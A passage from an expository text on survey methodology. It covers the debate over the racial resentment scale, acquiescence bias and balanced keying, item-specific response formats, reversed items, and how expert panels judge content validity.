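| Agrees, though slightly more militaristic than the statement | *k* × e^(2*d*) | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Disagrees: not militaristic enough | e^(3*d*) | 0% | 10% | 62% |

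The pacifist and the militarist each have a 38 per cent chance of agreeing, compared with 80 per cent for the moderate. This one answer cannot distinguish the pacifist from the militarist, so the model also uses the rest of the questionnaire. A person who rejects the statement about the army but agrees with a call for conquest probably found the army statement too timid.

How often summed scores go wrong in this way depends on the items. Developers of Likert scales usually drop items that correlate weakly with the total, and these tend to include the moderate ones. The remaining items are mostly strong statements for or against, which few people would reject for not going far enough. An unfolding model is therefore most useful for a scale that keeps its moderate items. It wouldn't fix the statement about beautiful churches, because people at both ends of the scale accept it for reasons unrelated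 to how close it is to their own view of the church.

### The racial resentment scale

Rice, in criticising attitude measurement, suggested a statement that expresses impatience with Black Americans for depending on sympathetic whites and ends "Force him to work and take care of himself." Thurstone replied that some judges would read it as favourable to Black people and others as unfavourable, so the sorting would eliminate it. Political scientists later built one of the most widely used scales in American survey research from statements on much the same theme.

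Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders created the racial resentment scale to measure a form of prejudice that people will admit to in an interview, and described it in their book *Divided by Color* (1996). The *Online Appendix for "Disfavor or Favor?"* (Agadjanian, Carey and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording of the four standard items, which the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has included since 1986. One item states that Irish, Italian, Jewish and other minorities overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and that "Blacks should do the same without any special favors." Another attributes the gap between Black and white Americans to a lack of effort. The other two are reverse-keyed, and concern the lasting effects of slavery and whether Black people have got less than they deserve.

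The main objection predates the scale's name. In 1986, Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock criticised research on "symbolic racism", a closely related concept with similar questions, for attributing racist motives to people who might have other motives. Someone who believes that everybody should get ahead through their own efforts, and that government should not help any group, has a reason to agree with the item about special favours whether or not they dislike Black people. If researchers then use the score to explain why the same person opposes welfare or affirmative action, their explanation may be circular, because the score and the opposition could both reflect conservatism.

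The scale's defenders can reply that individualism was always part of the construct. Kinder and Sanders defined racial resentment as a combination of white people's feelings towards Black people and their support for American values such as hard work. David Sears and P. J. Henry described symbolic racism similarly in *The Origins of Symbolic Racism* (2003). They found that it was related about equally to racial prejudice and political conservatism, and argued that people combined the two in a belief that Black Americans in particular fail to live up to individualist values.

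This reply partly answers the objection. If the construct combines individualism with ill feeling towards Black people, an individualist reason is not automatically irrelevant. But summed scoring doesn't require both elements to be present, as the definition does. A person who values self-reliance and has no ill feeling towards Black people lacks racial resentment as Kinder and Sanders define it, yet can honestly give the most resentful answer to the item about special favours. Definition alone can't settle the dispute, and researchers have looked for evidence of what produces the answers.

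### Changing the group

Researchers can separate the two motives by changing the race of the people a policy would help. Feldman and Huddy (2005) did this in an experiment with white respondents, reported in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race Conscious Programs*. *Can We Measure Racial Resentment*, in the student magazine Vanderbilt Political Review, summarises the results for two versions of a college scholarship programme, one for Black students and one for white students.

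Among liberals, people with higher resentment scores were less willing to support scholarships for Black students and slightly more willing to support them for white students. A general dislike of government aid cannot explain that pattern. Among conservatives, higher scores went with less support for both scholarship programmes, which suggests that the scale partly measured opposition to aid of any kind. But their support fell faster when the recipients were Black, which opposition to aid alone would not explain. The same score therefore seems to mean different things in the two groups, and it reflects ideology most among conservatives, who are also the most likely to score as resentful.

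According to Vanderbilt Political Review, Riley Carney and Ryan Enos replaced Black Americans in the scale's items with other groups, including Albanians and "Some Whites", and found no overall difference in the answers. If hostility towards Black people were the main reason for agreeing, people should have agreed less with statements about Albanians. Carney and Enos pointed to conservatism and belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, as explanations. In *Conservatism, Just World Belief, and Racism*, a summary of the work for a Harvard seminar, Enos (2017) concluded that the attitudes such scales measure do not match the usual scholarly interpretation of them.

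This is good evidence against reading every high score as hostility towards Black people, but it doesn't show that the scale has nothing to do with race. The averages can be equal because some respondents are harder on Black people than on Albanians while others are more sympathetic to Black people, and the differences cancel out. A respondent may also give the same answer about both groups for different reasons. They may say that Albanians should try harder because they believe in effort generally and have no other opinion about Albanians, but say the same of Black Americans out of long-held dislike.

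The substitution also changes the history behind the question, because Black Americans' history includes slavery and legal segregation and that of Albanians in America does not. To treat the two groups alike, a respondent has to regard this history as unimportant, and the researchers who developed the scale would count that view as part of what it measures. Critics interpret the same answers as applying a principle even-handedly. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether applying the same rule to both groups is fair.

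### Asking people for their reasons

In 2018, Cindy Kam and Camille Burge tested this more directly by giving the scale to Black and white respondents and asking them, after each item, to type what had gone through their minds. According to a passage that Agadjanian and colleagues quote in their appendix, the least resentful respondents of both races referred less to the character of Black Americans and more to discrimination built into society. Kam and Burge proposed renaming the scale "Structural versus Individual Attributions for Black Americans' Economic and Social Status", which describes beliefs about the causes of inequality rather than feelings.

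The problem is easy to see when Black respondents answer the scale. Kam and Burge (2019) cite research showing that Black Americans increasingly explain racial inequality by individual effort rather than structural barriers. Black respondents who agree that Black people should try harder are unlikely to be expressing the white prejudice that Kinder and Sanders designed the scale to measure. They may be thinking of self-reliance or advice they would give their own children.

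A second study of people's explanations gives the scale's defenders more support. In *Understanding "No Special Favors"*, Simmons and Bobo (2019) analysed how respondents explained their answers and found that the explanations were mostly about race and had little to do with non-racial politics. This is evidence against the claim that the scale simply measures conservatism. However, personal animosity towards Black people was much less prominent than concern about the relative position of racial groups. Respondents also drew on beliefs about whether race still matters in America and what causes inequality, and on values such as fairness and individualism.

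These results conflict less than the dispute suggests, because an answer can be about race without being hostile, as when someone believes, rightly or wrongly, that discrimination has largely ended. Simmons and Bobo show that the items make people think about race, and Kam and Burge show that much of this thinking concerns the causes of inequality. Neither study can rule out hidden hostility, since a person who dislikes Black people may be more comfortable writing about fairness than about that dislike.

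### High scores and low scores

The dispute has mostly concerned why people get high scores, but low scores can also have several causes. A low scorer might be indifferent to race or might actively favour Black people. Agadjanian and colleagues tested this in *Disfavor or Favor?* (2023) with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented people with randomly combined characteristics.

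The researchers planned to have 1,800 white Americans complete the scale and, about three weeks later, judge twenty pairs of job applicants. In half the pairs, the applicants were competing to become a biology professor at a state university, and in the other half, a city manager. The researchers randomly assigned the applicants' race, gender, age, university, experience, references, communication skills and writing, so respondents who ignored race should choose Black applicants about 50 per cent of the time. Most earlier studies had lacked such a neutral point. A vote for John McCain over Barack Obama, for example, could reflect any of the differences between the two men.

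To see why the neutral point matters, suppose that people with low resentment scores choose Black applicants 58 per cent of the time and people with high scores choose them 49 per cent of the time. A researcher who looked only at the relationship between resentment and choices might report prejudice among the high scorers. But the high scorers are nearly neutral, at one point below 50 per cent, and most of the difference comes from the low scorers' preference for Black applicants.

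Those percentages are invented, but in the actual results, too, the scale reflected favouring Black applicants substantially more than disfavouring them. This also makes the results for liberals in Feldman and Huddy's experiment harder to interpret. Support for Black students' scholarships may have fallen as scores rose because the least resentful liberals especially wanted to help Black students, not only because the more resentful wanted to deny them help.

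Published research rarely allows for this. Agadjanian and colleagues examined 19 papers that used the scale, all published in three leading political science journals since 2010, and found that 15 described it purely as a measure of negative attitudes. But the job experiment also has limits. A respondent who resents what they see as special treatment may not object to a well-qualified Black city manager, and people may try to seem fair when an applicant's race is openly listed.

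Researchers still use the scale to track changes in opinion. Kleinberg and Dyck (2025), in *White Democrats, Racial Liberalism, and Generational Change*, report that the youngest generation of white Democrats has become more liberal on it. But Agadjanian and colleagues had met people, especially young people, who thought it racist even to consider whether Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. When a 2014 exit poll in South Carolina included one of the scale's questions, some voters complained on social media that the question was racist. A young respondent may therefore reject an item either because they blame discrimination for inequality or because they object to the item itself, and both reasons produce the same low score.

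## Agreeing whatever the item says

Some people would have agreed with the statement about inventive genius whatever it had said. They agree because of the answer options, so a clearer or better-chosen statement may not change their answer. According to *Response Sets*, an Educational Testing Service report, a person's response style is fairly stable over time and carries over to other tests.

Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, describe three response styles. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree, extreme responding is a preference for the highest and lowest options, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle one. If two people like the church equally but one marks 5 where the other marks 4, their total scores on ten forward-keyed items will differ by ten points.

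Careless answering can look like acquiescence. Schmitt and Stuits (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, describe a student who thinks a teacher is above average and marks 4 beside every item on the evaluation form, including the criticisms. The student has read a few items, guessed what the rest are about and stopped reading. If the form had opened with criticisms, the same student might have marked 2 beside every item.

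Unlike acquiescence, social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, depends on what the item says. Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, call it a response set to distinguish it from a response style, though older writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Reversing an item separates the two tendencies. A person who wants to seem honest will agree with "I return what I borrow" and disagree with "I keep what I borrow", while a strongly acquiescent person will agree with both.

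Over a hundred studies have found that some people agree with almost any assertion, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* puts the share at roughly 10 per cent. Saris and colleagues list three explanations, each with some support. Some people are agreeable by temperament. Others assume the researcher believes the statements, and defer to the researcher as someone of higher status. Others are saving effort. People tend to look for reasons a claim is true before reasons it is false, so those who stop early end up agreeing.

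Messick (1966) recounts in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* that psychologists first thought of acquiescence more narrowly, as consistent differences in how likely people are to agree with items they don't know how to answer. If that is right, acquiescence should distort answers most where items are obscure or ambiguous, and little where people know their answer.

### The F-scale

The longest dispute about acquiescence concerned the F-scale, which Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) to measure susceptibility to fascism. Its items were sweeping opinions, such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." Agreeing with an item always counted as authoritarian, so a person who agreed with everything got the highest possible score.

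Scores on the F-scale correlated with measures of ethnocentrism, rigidity, xenophobia and suggestibility, among others. Jackson and Messick suggested in *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes* (1956) that these correlations might be due more to a habit of agreeing than to the items' content. People with less education also scored as more authoritarian, but Angus Campbell and colleagues warned in *The American Voter* (1960) that such people were more likely to acquiesce.

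To test whether people were agreeing regardless of what the items said, researchers wrote reversed versions of them. If both versions measured authoritarianism, they should have ranked people in a similar order. Schmitt and Stuits report that in two studies from the late 1950s, the original and reversed scales correlated only .20.

Acquiescence is not the only possible cause of that very poor result. It is hard to write the exact opposite of a sweeping opinion. A parent could agree that children should respect authority and also that they should learn to question it, thinking of a teacher in the first case and a bully in the second. The psychologist Milton Rokeach also proposed an explanation other than response bias for why people agree with both an item and its reversal. Druckman, in *Double agreement with reversed items*, found that such answers on a dogmatism scale were inconsistent by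 only about one answer category on average, which looks more like mild assent to both statements than blind agreement.

In "The Great Response-Style Myth" (1965), Leonard Rorer argued that psychologists had greatly exaggerated response styles. One of his main points was that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlate. If acquiescence were a general trait, people who agreed too readily on one questionnaire should have done so on the next. Rorer and Lewis Goldberg also reversed the items of the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and found that the original and reversed scales correlated highly.

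John Ray, who defends balanced scales in *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), replies that acquiescence has its own correlates, so anything that correlates with a scale whose items are all worded in the same direction has at least two possible explanations. This seems right even if Rorer was right that there is no general trait of yea-saying, because a habit that appears on only one questionnaire can still distort its scores.

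Peabody reconciled much of the evidence in *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* (1966), concluding that response bias was a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI. The items in the authoritarianism scales were ambiguous and all scored in one direction. Peabody interpreted the bias as a tendency people fall back on when uncertain, which fits the original idea of acquiescence. So while some readers take an ambiguous item in the wrong sense, others agree with it simply because they are unsure what it means.

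### The algebra of balanced keying

A balanced scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a simple model of how this separates a trait from acquiescence, and apply it to people as well as to language models:

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *e*

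Here *m* is the midpoint of the answer scale and *θ* (theta) is the person's trait on the same scale. The key *k* is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed items. The bias *b* is positive for a person who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree, and *e* is random noise. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

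With enough items of each kind, the noise roughly cancels out:

forward mean = *θ* + *b*

reverse mean = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Rearranging gives:

*θ* = *m* + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

*b* = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − *m*

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, a person averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and the agreement bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. This person is mildly in favour and strongly inclined to agree. A scale with only forward-keyed items would give a score of 4.2, while one with only reverse-keyed items would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, on the other side of the midpoint. The ordinary score on a balanced scale is the average of 4.2 and 2.6, which equals the trait score of 3.4,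 so researchers who only want the trait can use the usual scoring.

The formulas work less well for some other respondents.

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly in favour, tends to agree | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Agrees with everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| In favour, prefers the end options | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Equally in favour, avoids the end options | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

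A person who agrees with every item gets a neutral score of 3.0. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think such people belong in the middle. These respondents' bias of 1.0 still distinguishes them from people who are really neutral, so a researcher can find them and check whether the results change without them.

Balanced keying does not correct for extreme responding. The last two people in the table have the same attitude and a bias of zero, but they get different scores. Balanced keying can also fail to correct for social desirability. Someone who wants to seem honest agrees with the flattering items and rejects the unflattering ones, as an honest person would, so the formulas count the pretence as part of the trait.

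Meyer and colleagues applied the model to 20,993 people who had answered a nearly balanced questionnaire about five personality traits. The bias accounted for only 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Rorer's scepticism therefore seems largely justified for plain questions about people's own habits and feelings.

Political scales give more cause for concern. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) covers scales of dispositions such as populism, racism and sexism, and reports 160 tests in which acquiescence could severely distort relationships between constructs and even reverse their sign. In the model above, if both scales are forward-keyed and the bias is unrelated to either trait, the covariance of the scores is the covariance of the traits plus the variance of the bias. If the bias has a variance of 0.16, two traits with a covariance of −0.10 will appear positively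 related, with a covariance of +0.06. Balancing the scales should help, although in the same research the estimated relationships changed with the statistical model as well as the balance of the items.

### Apparent belief in conspiracy theories

A researcher measuring how many people believe a particular claim can't average over a whole scale, but can ask different people opposite versions of one question. Hill and Roberts (2023, corrected in 2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, did this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For example, they asked some respondents whether it was true that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others whether it was true that he did not. If the wording made no difference, the share accepting the first statement would equal the share rejecting the second.

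On all but one of the questions, more respondents appeared to hold the belief with the original wording than with the reversed wording. For example, 64 per cent agreed with the true statement that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22 per cent rejected the opposite statement. On another question, 24 per cent agreed that people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12 per cent rejected the statement that they do not need to be.

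The algebra of balanced keying also applies to these groups. If acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings, the bias is half the gap between the two figures, and the best estimate of belief is their midpoint. This gives an estimate of 43 per cent for the emails, with a bias of 21 points, and 18 per cent for violence, with a bias of 6 points.

When few people hold a belief, even a slight tendency to agree with any statement can account for most of the agreement a survey finds. Suppose 2 per cent of people believe a conspiracy theory and a tenth of the other 98 per cent agree with any statement put to them. A survey will find 11.8 per cent in agreement, and about five in six of those who agree will not believe the theory.

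In Hill and Roberts's survey, 80 per cent agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52 per cent disagreed that candidates "need not accept" one. Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap, because some people who think candidates should accept defeat may have missed the word "not" and agreed with both statements. For an unpopular claim, the same mistake would narrow the gap, because people who reject the claim would also disagree with its negation.

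The quality of the sample matters even more. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that 14 people in Hill and Roberts's data had a missing education level recorded as −3105. Correcting the error left the main result intact but reversed a secondary one, so that acquiescence now appeared most common among people with postgraduate degrees, contrary to decades of research.

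In August 2025, Cruz and colleagues therefore repeated the questions about the 2016 election and added some about the 2024 election. They used both Lucid, the original survey platform, and Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record for quality.

| Survey | Respondents analysed | Average gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points |
| Lucid, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points |
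| Bovitz–Forthright, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points |

In the better panel, the gap was less than half as large and was unrelated to education. Cruz and colleagues concluded that many Lucid respondents who reported postgraduate degrees were inattentive or had lied about their education. Among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check, the relationship with education was weaker but still present, so the checks did not solve the problem. People who read the questions therefore do acquiesce, but probably much less than the original figures suggested.

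### Asking for the answer directly

Researchers can write items that don't ask respondents whether they agree. For example, a survey can replace the statement "My overall health is excellent" with the question "How would you rate your health overall?" and offer options from "excellent" to "very bad". Saris and colleagues call these item-specific options. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has adopted this approach for some questions.

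Item-specific options also save respondents a step. To answer the statement about health, people have to judge their health and then translate that judgement into a degree of agreement. One person may choose "strongly disagree" because their health is terrible, and another because they are certain it is merely good.

Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, each covering between 10 and 23 countries. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats, about an hour apart. The researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate each question's reliability and what they call its validity, the share of the consistent variation that comes from the opinion rather than the format. Validity in this sense is much narrower than construct validity. A question's quality is its reliability multiplied by its validity, which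 gives the share of all variation in the answers that comes from the opinion.

For a question about admitting immigrants of a different race or ethnic group, the five-point agree/disagree version had a reliability of .92 and a validity of .55, for a quality of .51. The item-specific version had a lower reliability, .89, but a validity of 1, so its quality was .89. Most of the other results also favoured item-specific options.

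| Topic | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two questions) | .74 to .76 | .18 to .40 |
| The respondent's job | .76 to .82 | .58 to .64 |
| Admitting immigrants | .76 to .89 | .44 to .51 |
| Effects of immigration | .76 to .81 | .21 to .47 |

The table leaves out a third question about doctors, on whether they keep the whole truth from their patients. Its item-specific version had a quality of only .21, while one agree/disagree version reached .48. Patients can hardly know how often doctors hide things from them, whatever response options they are given.

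Some of the differences may come from the wording of the questions. On admitting immigrants, the item-specific version asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or none, while the agree/disagree version stated that it should allow "more". A person who thought the country already admitted plenty could answer "many" and still disagree with "more". All three agree/disagree statements contained "more", so the effect of this difference in meaning would have appeared as an effect of the format.

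The questions about work matched more closely, although their statements used options from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of degrees of agreement. The advantage was smaller there, about .80 against .60, and came from reliability, not validity. The improvement is still worthwhile, but the result suggests that acquiescence explains only part of the problem with agree/disagree questions.

### The cost of reversed items

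Researchers who keep the agree/disagree format need reversed items to detect acquiescence, and the easiest way to reverse an item is to insert "not". Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, tested how this affects reliability among Dutch voters. The reliability of "It is important that many citizens vote" fell from .46 to .36 when "not" was added, and that of a statement about being ashamed of not voting fell from .61 to .44. They also cite a 1961 experiment in which people judged whether statements about numbers were true. They made mistakes on 2 per cent of the affirmative statements and 35 per cent of those containing "not", such as "6 is not an even number".

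Writers can use an opposite word instead, but this may change the meaning. Someone who would hesitate to say "I am a good person" does not necessarily think "I am a bad person".

Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues gave 374 people in Spain three versions of a questionnaire about self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities), at least a week apart. One version had only positive items, one had only reversed items, and one had ten of each. The mixed version was less reliable and its scores varied less, so the researchers called mixing the two kinds of item a questionable practice.

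However, both results follow algebraically if mixing works as intended. In a one-way scale, differences in acquiescence add to the spread of the scores and make the items correlate more strongly. A balanced scale cancels that contribution, so some of the lost reliability may have come from consistent agreeing rather than consistent attitudes. But the answers to the mixed version fitted a single trait less well, which could mean that switching between positive and reversed items confused people.

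Schmitt and Stults showed that only a few confused or careless respondents can mislead a researcher who uses factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items into factors according to how strongly their answers correlate. Researchers often find that the reversed items form a separate factor, and then look for a trait to explain it.

Schmitt and Stuits simulated answers from 400 people, using correlations from three real sets of 30 items. They reversed 4, 8 or 12 of the items and had some of the simulated people answer these as if they were not reversed. When everyone read carefully, the reversed items were scattered across the factors. When 10 per cent of people were careless, the reversed items typically dominated the first factor, and at 15 per cent all of them belonged to it. The pattern was similar for all three sets.

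The simulation shows that carelessness can create such a factor, but not that it has done so in any particular study. The same problem could arise in a well-known questionnaire about stress at work, where all eight items on "role conflict" describe stressful conditions and all six on "role ambiguity" describe comfortable ones. If the two sets of items form separate factors, conflict and ambiguity may be different problems, or some employees may simply not have noticed the change of direction.

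Schmitt and Stuits recommend looking for respondents who overlook reversed items before analysing the data. On a seven-point scale, someone who mostly marks 5 and 6 but scores 2 and 3 on the reversed items after recoding has probably missed the reversals. Without reversed items, the same person would have received an unremarkable high score.

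## Why experts rarely agree unanimously on items

Researchers usually show the item pool to a panel of experts to catch faulty items before any respondent sees them. Thurstone's sorters only had to place each statement on a line. A modern panel may have to judge whether each item is clear and relevant to the construct, and whether it belongs to this construct or to a similar one. Researchers then report these judgments as evidence of content validity, the degree to which a set of items covers the construct and nothing else.

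Many researchers skip this step. Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, examined 56 articles that introduced new scales in four leading journals of management and work psychology. All but one reported reliability, but 33 reported no content validation. When researchers did use judges, the most common panel size was three.

### Counting approvals

In 1975 the American psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a way of scoring panels, originally for tests used in hiring. Each expert calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n_e of the N experts call it essential, then:

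content validity ratio = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If four of five experts call it essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = .60.

To decide whether .60 is high enough, Lawshe asked how often a panel would score that high if its members tossed coins. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated the exact probabilities. Five coin-tossers all approve an item 3 per cent of the time, which is under the usual limit of 5 per cent, but at least four of them approve it 19 per cent of the time. A panel of five therefore has to be unanimous, and so does a panel of six or seven. A panel of ten needs nine approvals, and a panel of twenty needs fifteen.

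The requirement that all five experts agree is based on the assumption that an expert answering at random would pick "essential" half the time. Lawshe's experts choose among three answers, and if each answer were equally likely, at least four of the five would pick "essential" only 4.5 per cent of the time. One dissenter would then be acceptable. Either way, more agreement than expected by chance shows only that the panel leans towards approving an item, not that the panel is right.

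Researchers can also get the cut-offs wrong. Ayre and Scally found mistakes in a recalculated table from 2012, whose cut-offs are too low, and advised against using it. The software package *contentValidity* (Alqahtani, 2026) still uses that table and describes its values as corrected.

Nursing researchers more often use the item-level content validity index. Experts rate an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. Lynn, who set out the standard rules in 1986, required full agreement from panels of five or fewer and allowed some dissent in larger ones. A common cut-off today is .78.

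Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, defended the index but added a correction for chance. If A of the N experts approve, the correction first finds the probability that exactly A coin-tossers would:

p = N! / (A! (N − A)!) × 0.5^N

corrected index = (index − p) / (1 − p)

For four approvals out of five, p is 5/32, or .16, and the corrected index is (.80 − .16)/(1 − .16) = .76. For eight out of ten it is .79, because a larger panel is less likely to reach 80% approval by chance. The correction never changes a unanimous result, so if three experts decided by tossing coins, they would all approve an item one time in eight, and its corrected index would still be 1.00.

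### Sorting items into constructs

An expert who sees only one definition may approve an item that fits another construct just as well. In 1991 Anderson and Gerbing dealt with this by giving judges several definitions and asking them to assign each item to one. As judges, they preferred ordinary people who resembled the eventual respondents. In their demonstration, two groups of 20 students sorted 35 items among five personality traits. The item "I take dares just for fun", for example, belonged under thrill-seeking.

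Anderson and Gerbing calculated two figures, with n_c the number of judges who choose the intended construct and n_o the number who choose its most popular rival:

proportion of substantive agreement = n_c / N

substantive-validity coefficient = (n_c − n_o) / N

Suppose that 12 of 20 judges put the item about dares under thrill-seeking. The first figure is 12/20 = .60, wherever the other eight put it. If all eight choose "unreflective", the second figure is (12 − 8)/20 = .20, and the researcher knows which two traits the item fails to distinguish. If the eight split evenly among the four other traits, the second figure is (12 − 2)/20 = .50, and the item is more likely to be vague.

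According to Colquitt and colleagues, both figures predicted how strongly answers to an item would later correlate with answers to the rest of its scale. But neither figure can show that a scale is missing an item it needs, because judges sort only the items they are given.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Even a sound item often fails to get every expert's approval. Suppose each expert independently approves a sound item with probability 0.9. The probability that five experts all approve it is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, and for ten experts it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Out of 40 sound items, a panel of five would pass about 24 unanimously and a panel of ten about 14.

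The table compares this with more lenient rules. It also includes a doubtful item, which each expert approves with probability 0.5.

| Approvals required | Sound item passes | Doubtful item passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 3% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 92% | 19% |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 74% | 1% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% |

Requiring approval from eight of ten experts excludes doubtful items almost as well as requiring it from all five members of a smaller panel, and it keeps far more of the good ones. A researcher who can find ten experts therefore has little reason to insist on unanimity.

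The same arithmetic affects the figure reported for a whole scale. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that researchers were using one name for two figures. Some averaged the index over all the items, and others reported the share of items that every expert had approved. If all the items are sound in the sense above, the average will be about .90 for a panel of any size. The share with unanimous approval will be about .59 with five experts and .35 with ten, so adding five experts would make an unchanged scale look worse.

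Real experts' judgments are not independent, because people who trained in the same field tend to like the same items. This makes unanimity more common than these figures suggest, but also less informative, because the fifth expert may be approving an item for the same reasons as the first.

### Different definitions and different respondents

Experts can also disagree because they have different constructs in mind. Saris (2012), in *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions*, describes researchers who wanted opinions on a policy of income equality and asked whether the government should make sure that people get a job. Saris regards this as a question about full employment. An expert who thinks of income equality as a narrower gap in pay would reject it too, while one who thinks mainly of poverty among the unemployed might accept it. Saris adds that researchers often write questions without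 saying what they want to measure, so a panel has nothing definite to judge them against.

Something similar may have happened with a recent scale of software professionals' attitudes to their tools and working practices. Kuutila, Ralph and colleagues (2025), in *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)*, asked 23 academics to score how favourable each of 82 items was, from −5 to +5. On the items about technical infrastructure, two experts' scores totalled 15 and 29, while the others' totals ranged from 77 to 154. Kuutila and colleagues took this as a sign that the two had misunderstood the task or the rating scale, and excluded their scores for those items.

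The two experts may plausibly have misunderstood the instructions, or they may have understood them and had a different idea of technical infrastructure. Kuutila and colleagues say that the line between technical and "sociotechnical" infrastructure is not self-evident to practitioners, and that version control systems can count as either. Dropping the two experts improved the panel's agreement but did not establish why they had disagreed.

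Experts who agree on the construct may still disagree about an item because they picture different people answering it. A study in Science.gov's *Sample records for content validity index* examined a questionnaire about children's pain, previously reported as valid for student nurses in the United Kingdom, before its use in Australia. Ten paediatric nurses rated the relevance of its 68 items, and 31 items scored below .78, meaning that at least three nurses rejected each of them. The nurses had to judge the questionnaire for a different health system, and they probably didn't all have the same wards or colleagues in mind.

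### Judges with attitudes of their own

Thurstone's method depends on judges being able to set their own views aside. E. D. Hinckley tested whether they can in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932) by having groups with opposed attitudes sort the same statements about Black Americans. The groups' placements correlated very highly, which seemed to settle the matter in Thurstone's favour.

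In 1952, Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif used Hinckley's statements to test again whether judges' own attitudes affect how they sort items. Black judges, and white judges with strongly pro-Black attitudes, placed many of the moderate statements towards the hostile end of the scale. Hinckley had discarded judges who put too many statements in one pile, assuming they were careless. Hovland and Sherif found that people with strong attitudes often sort this way, so Hinckley's rule had removed many of the judges most likely to show an effect.

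The two results are compatible, because a high correlation requires only that judges spread the statements out in a similar pattern. Sherif (1960), in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, makes the general point that people with different attitudes may put items in the same order and still group them differently. For example, neutral judges might place five statements about war at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with higher numbers more militarist. Committed pacifists, who find almost any tolerance of war alarming, might place them at 2, 5, 8, 10 and 11. The placements would correlate .98, but the middle statement would differ by two piles. A respondent who ticks only that statement would score 6 on a scale based on the neutral judges' placements and 8 on one based on the pacifists'.

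A modern panel can also agree on an item because its members share an attitude rather than because the item is good. Peace researchers might all approve a lukewarm statement about the army as a clear sign of militarism, while a panel that included some officers would split over it.

### Do experts find the bad items?

Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, compared expert review with other ways of judging a question. They wrote three questions on each of five topics, such as helpful neighbours and visits to the doctor. Four specialists in questionnaire design, two of whom had written standard textbooks, rated the 15 questions from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). Interviewers also asked 45 people the questions, had them think aloud as they answered, and recorded how often these respondents had trouble.

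The researchers then analyzed answers from two large web surveys. They estimated a question's validity from its correlation with another question that should be related to it. They also used latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers hidden groups, such as people who do and don't worry about their diet, from the answers to all three questions on a topic. The method also estimates how often each question puts people in the wrong group.

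If all the methods detected the same faults, questions the experts disliked should have caused more trouble in interviews, produced more errors and had lower validity.

| Measures compared across the 15 questions | Expected sign | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings and latent class errors | + | .53 |
| Experts' ratings and trouble in interviews | + | −.41 |
| Experts' ratings and estimated validity | − | .33 |
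| Trouble in interviews and estimated validity | − | −.56 |
| Trouble in interviews and latent class errors | + | −.57 |

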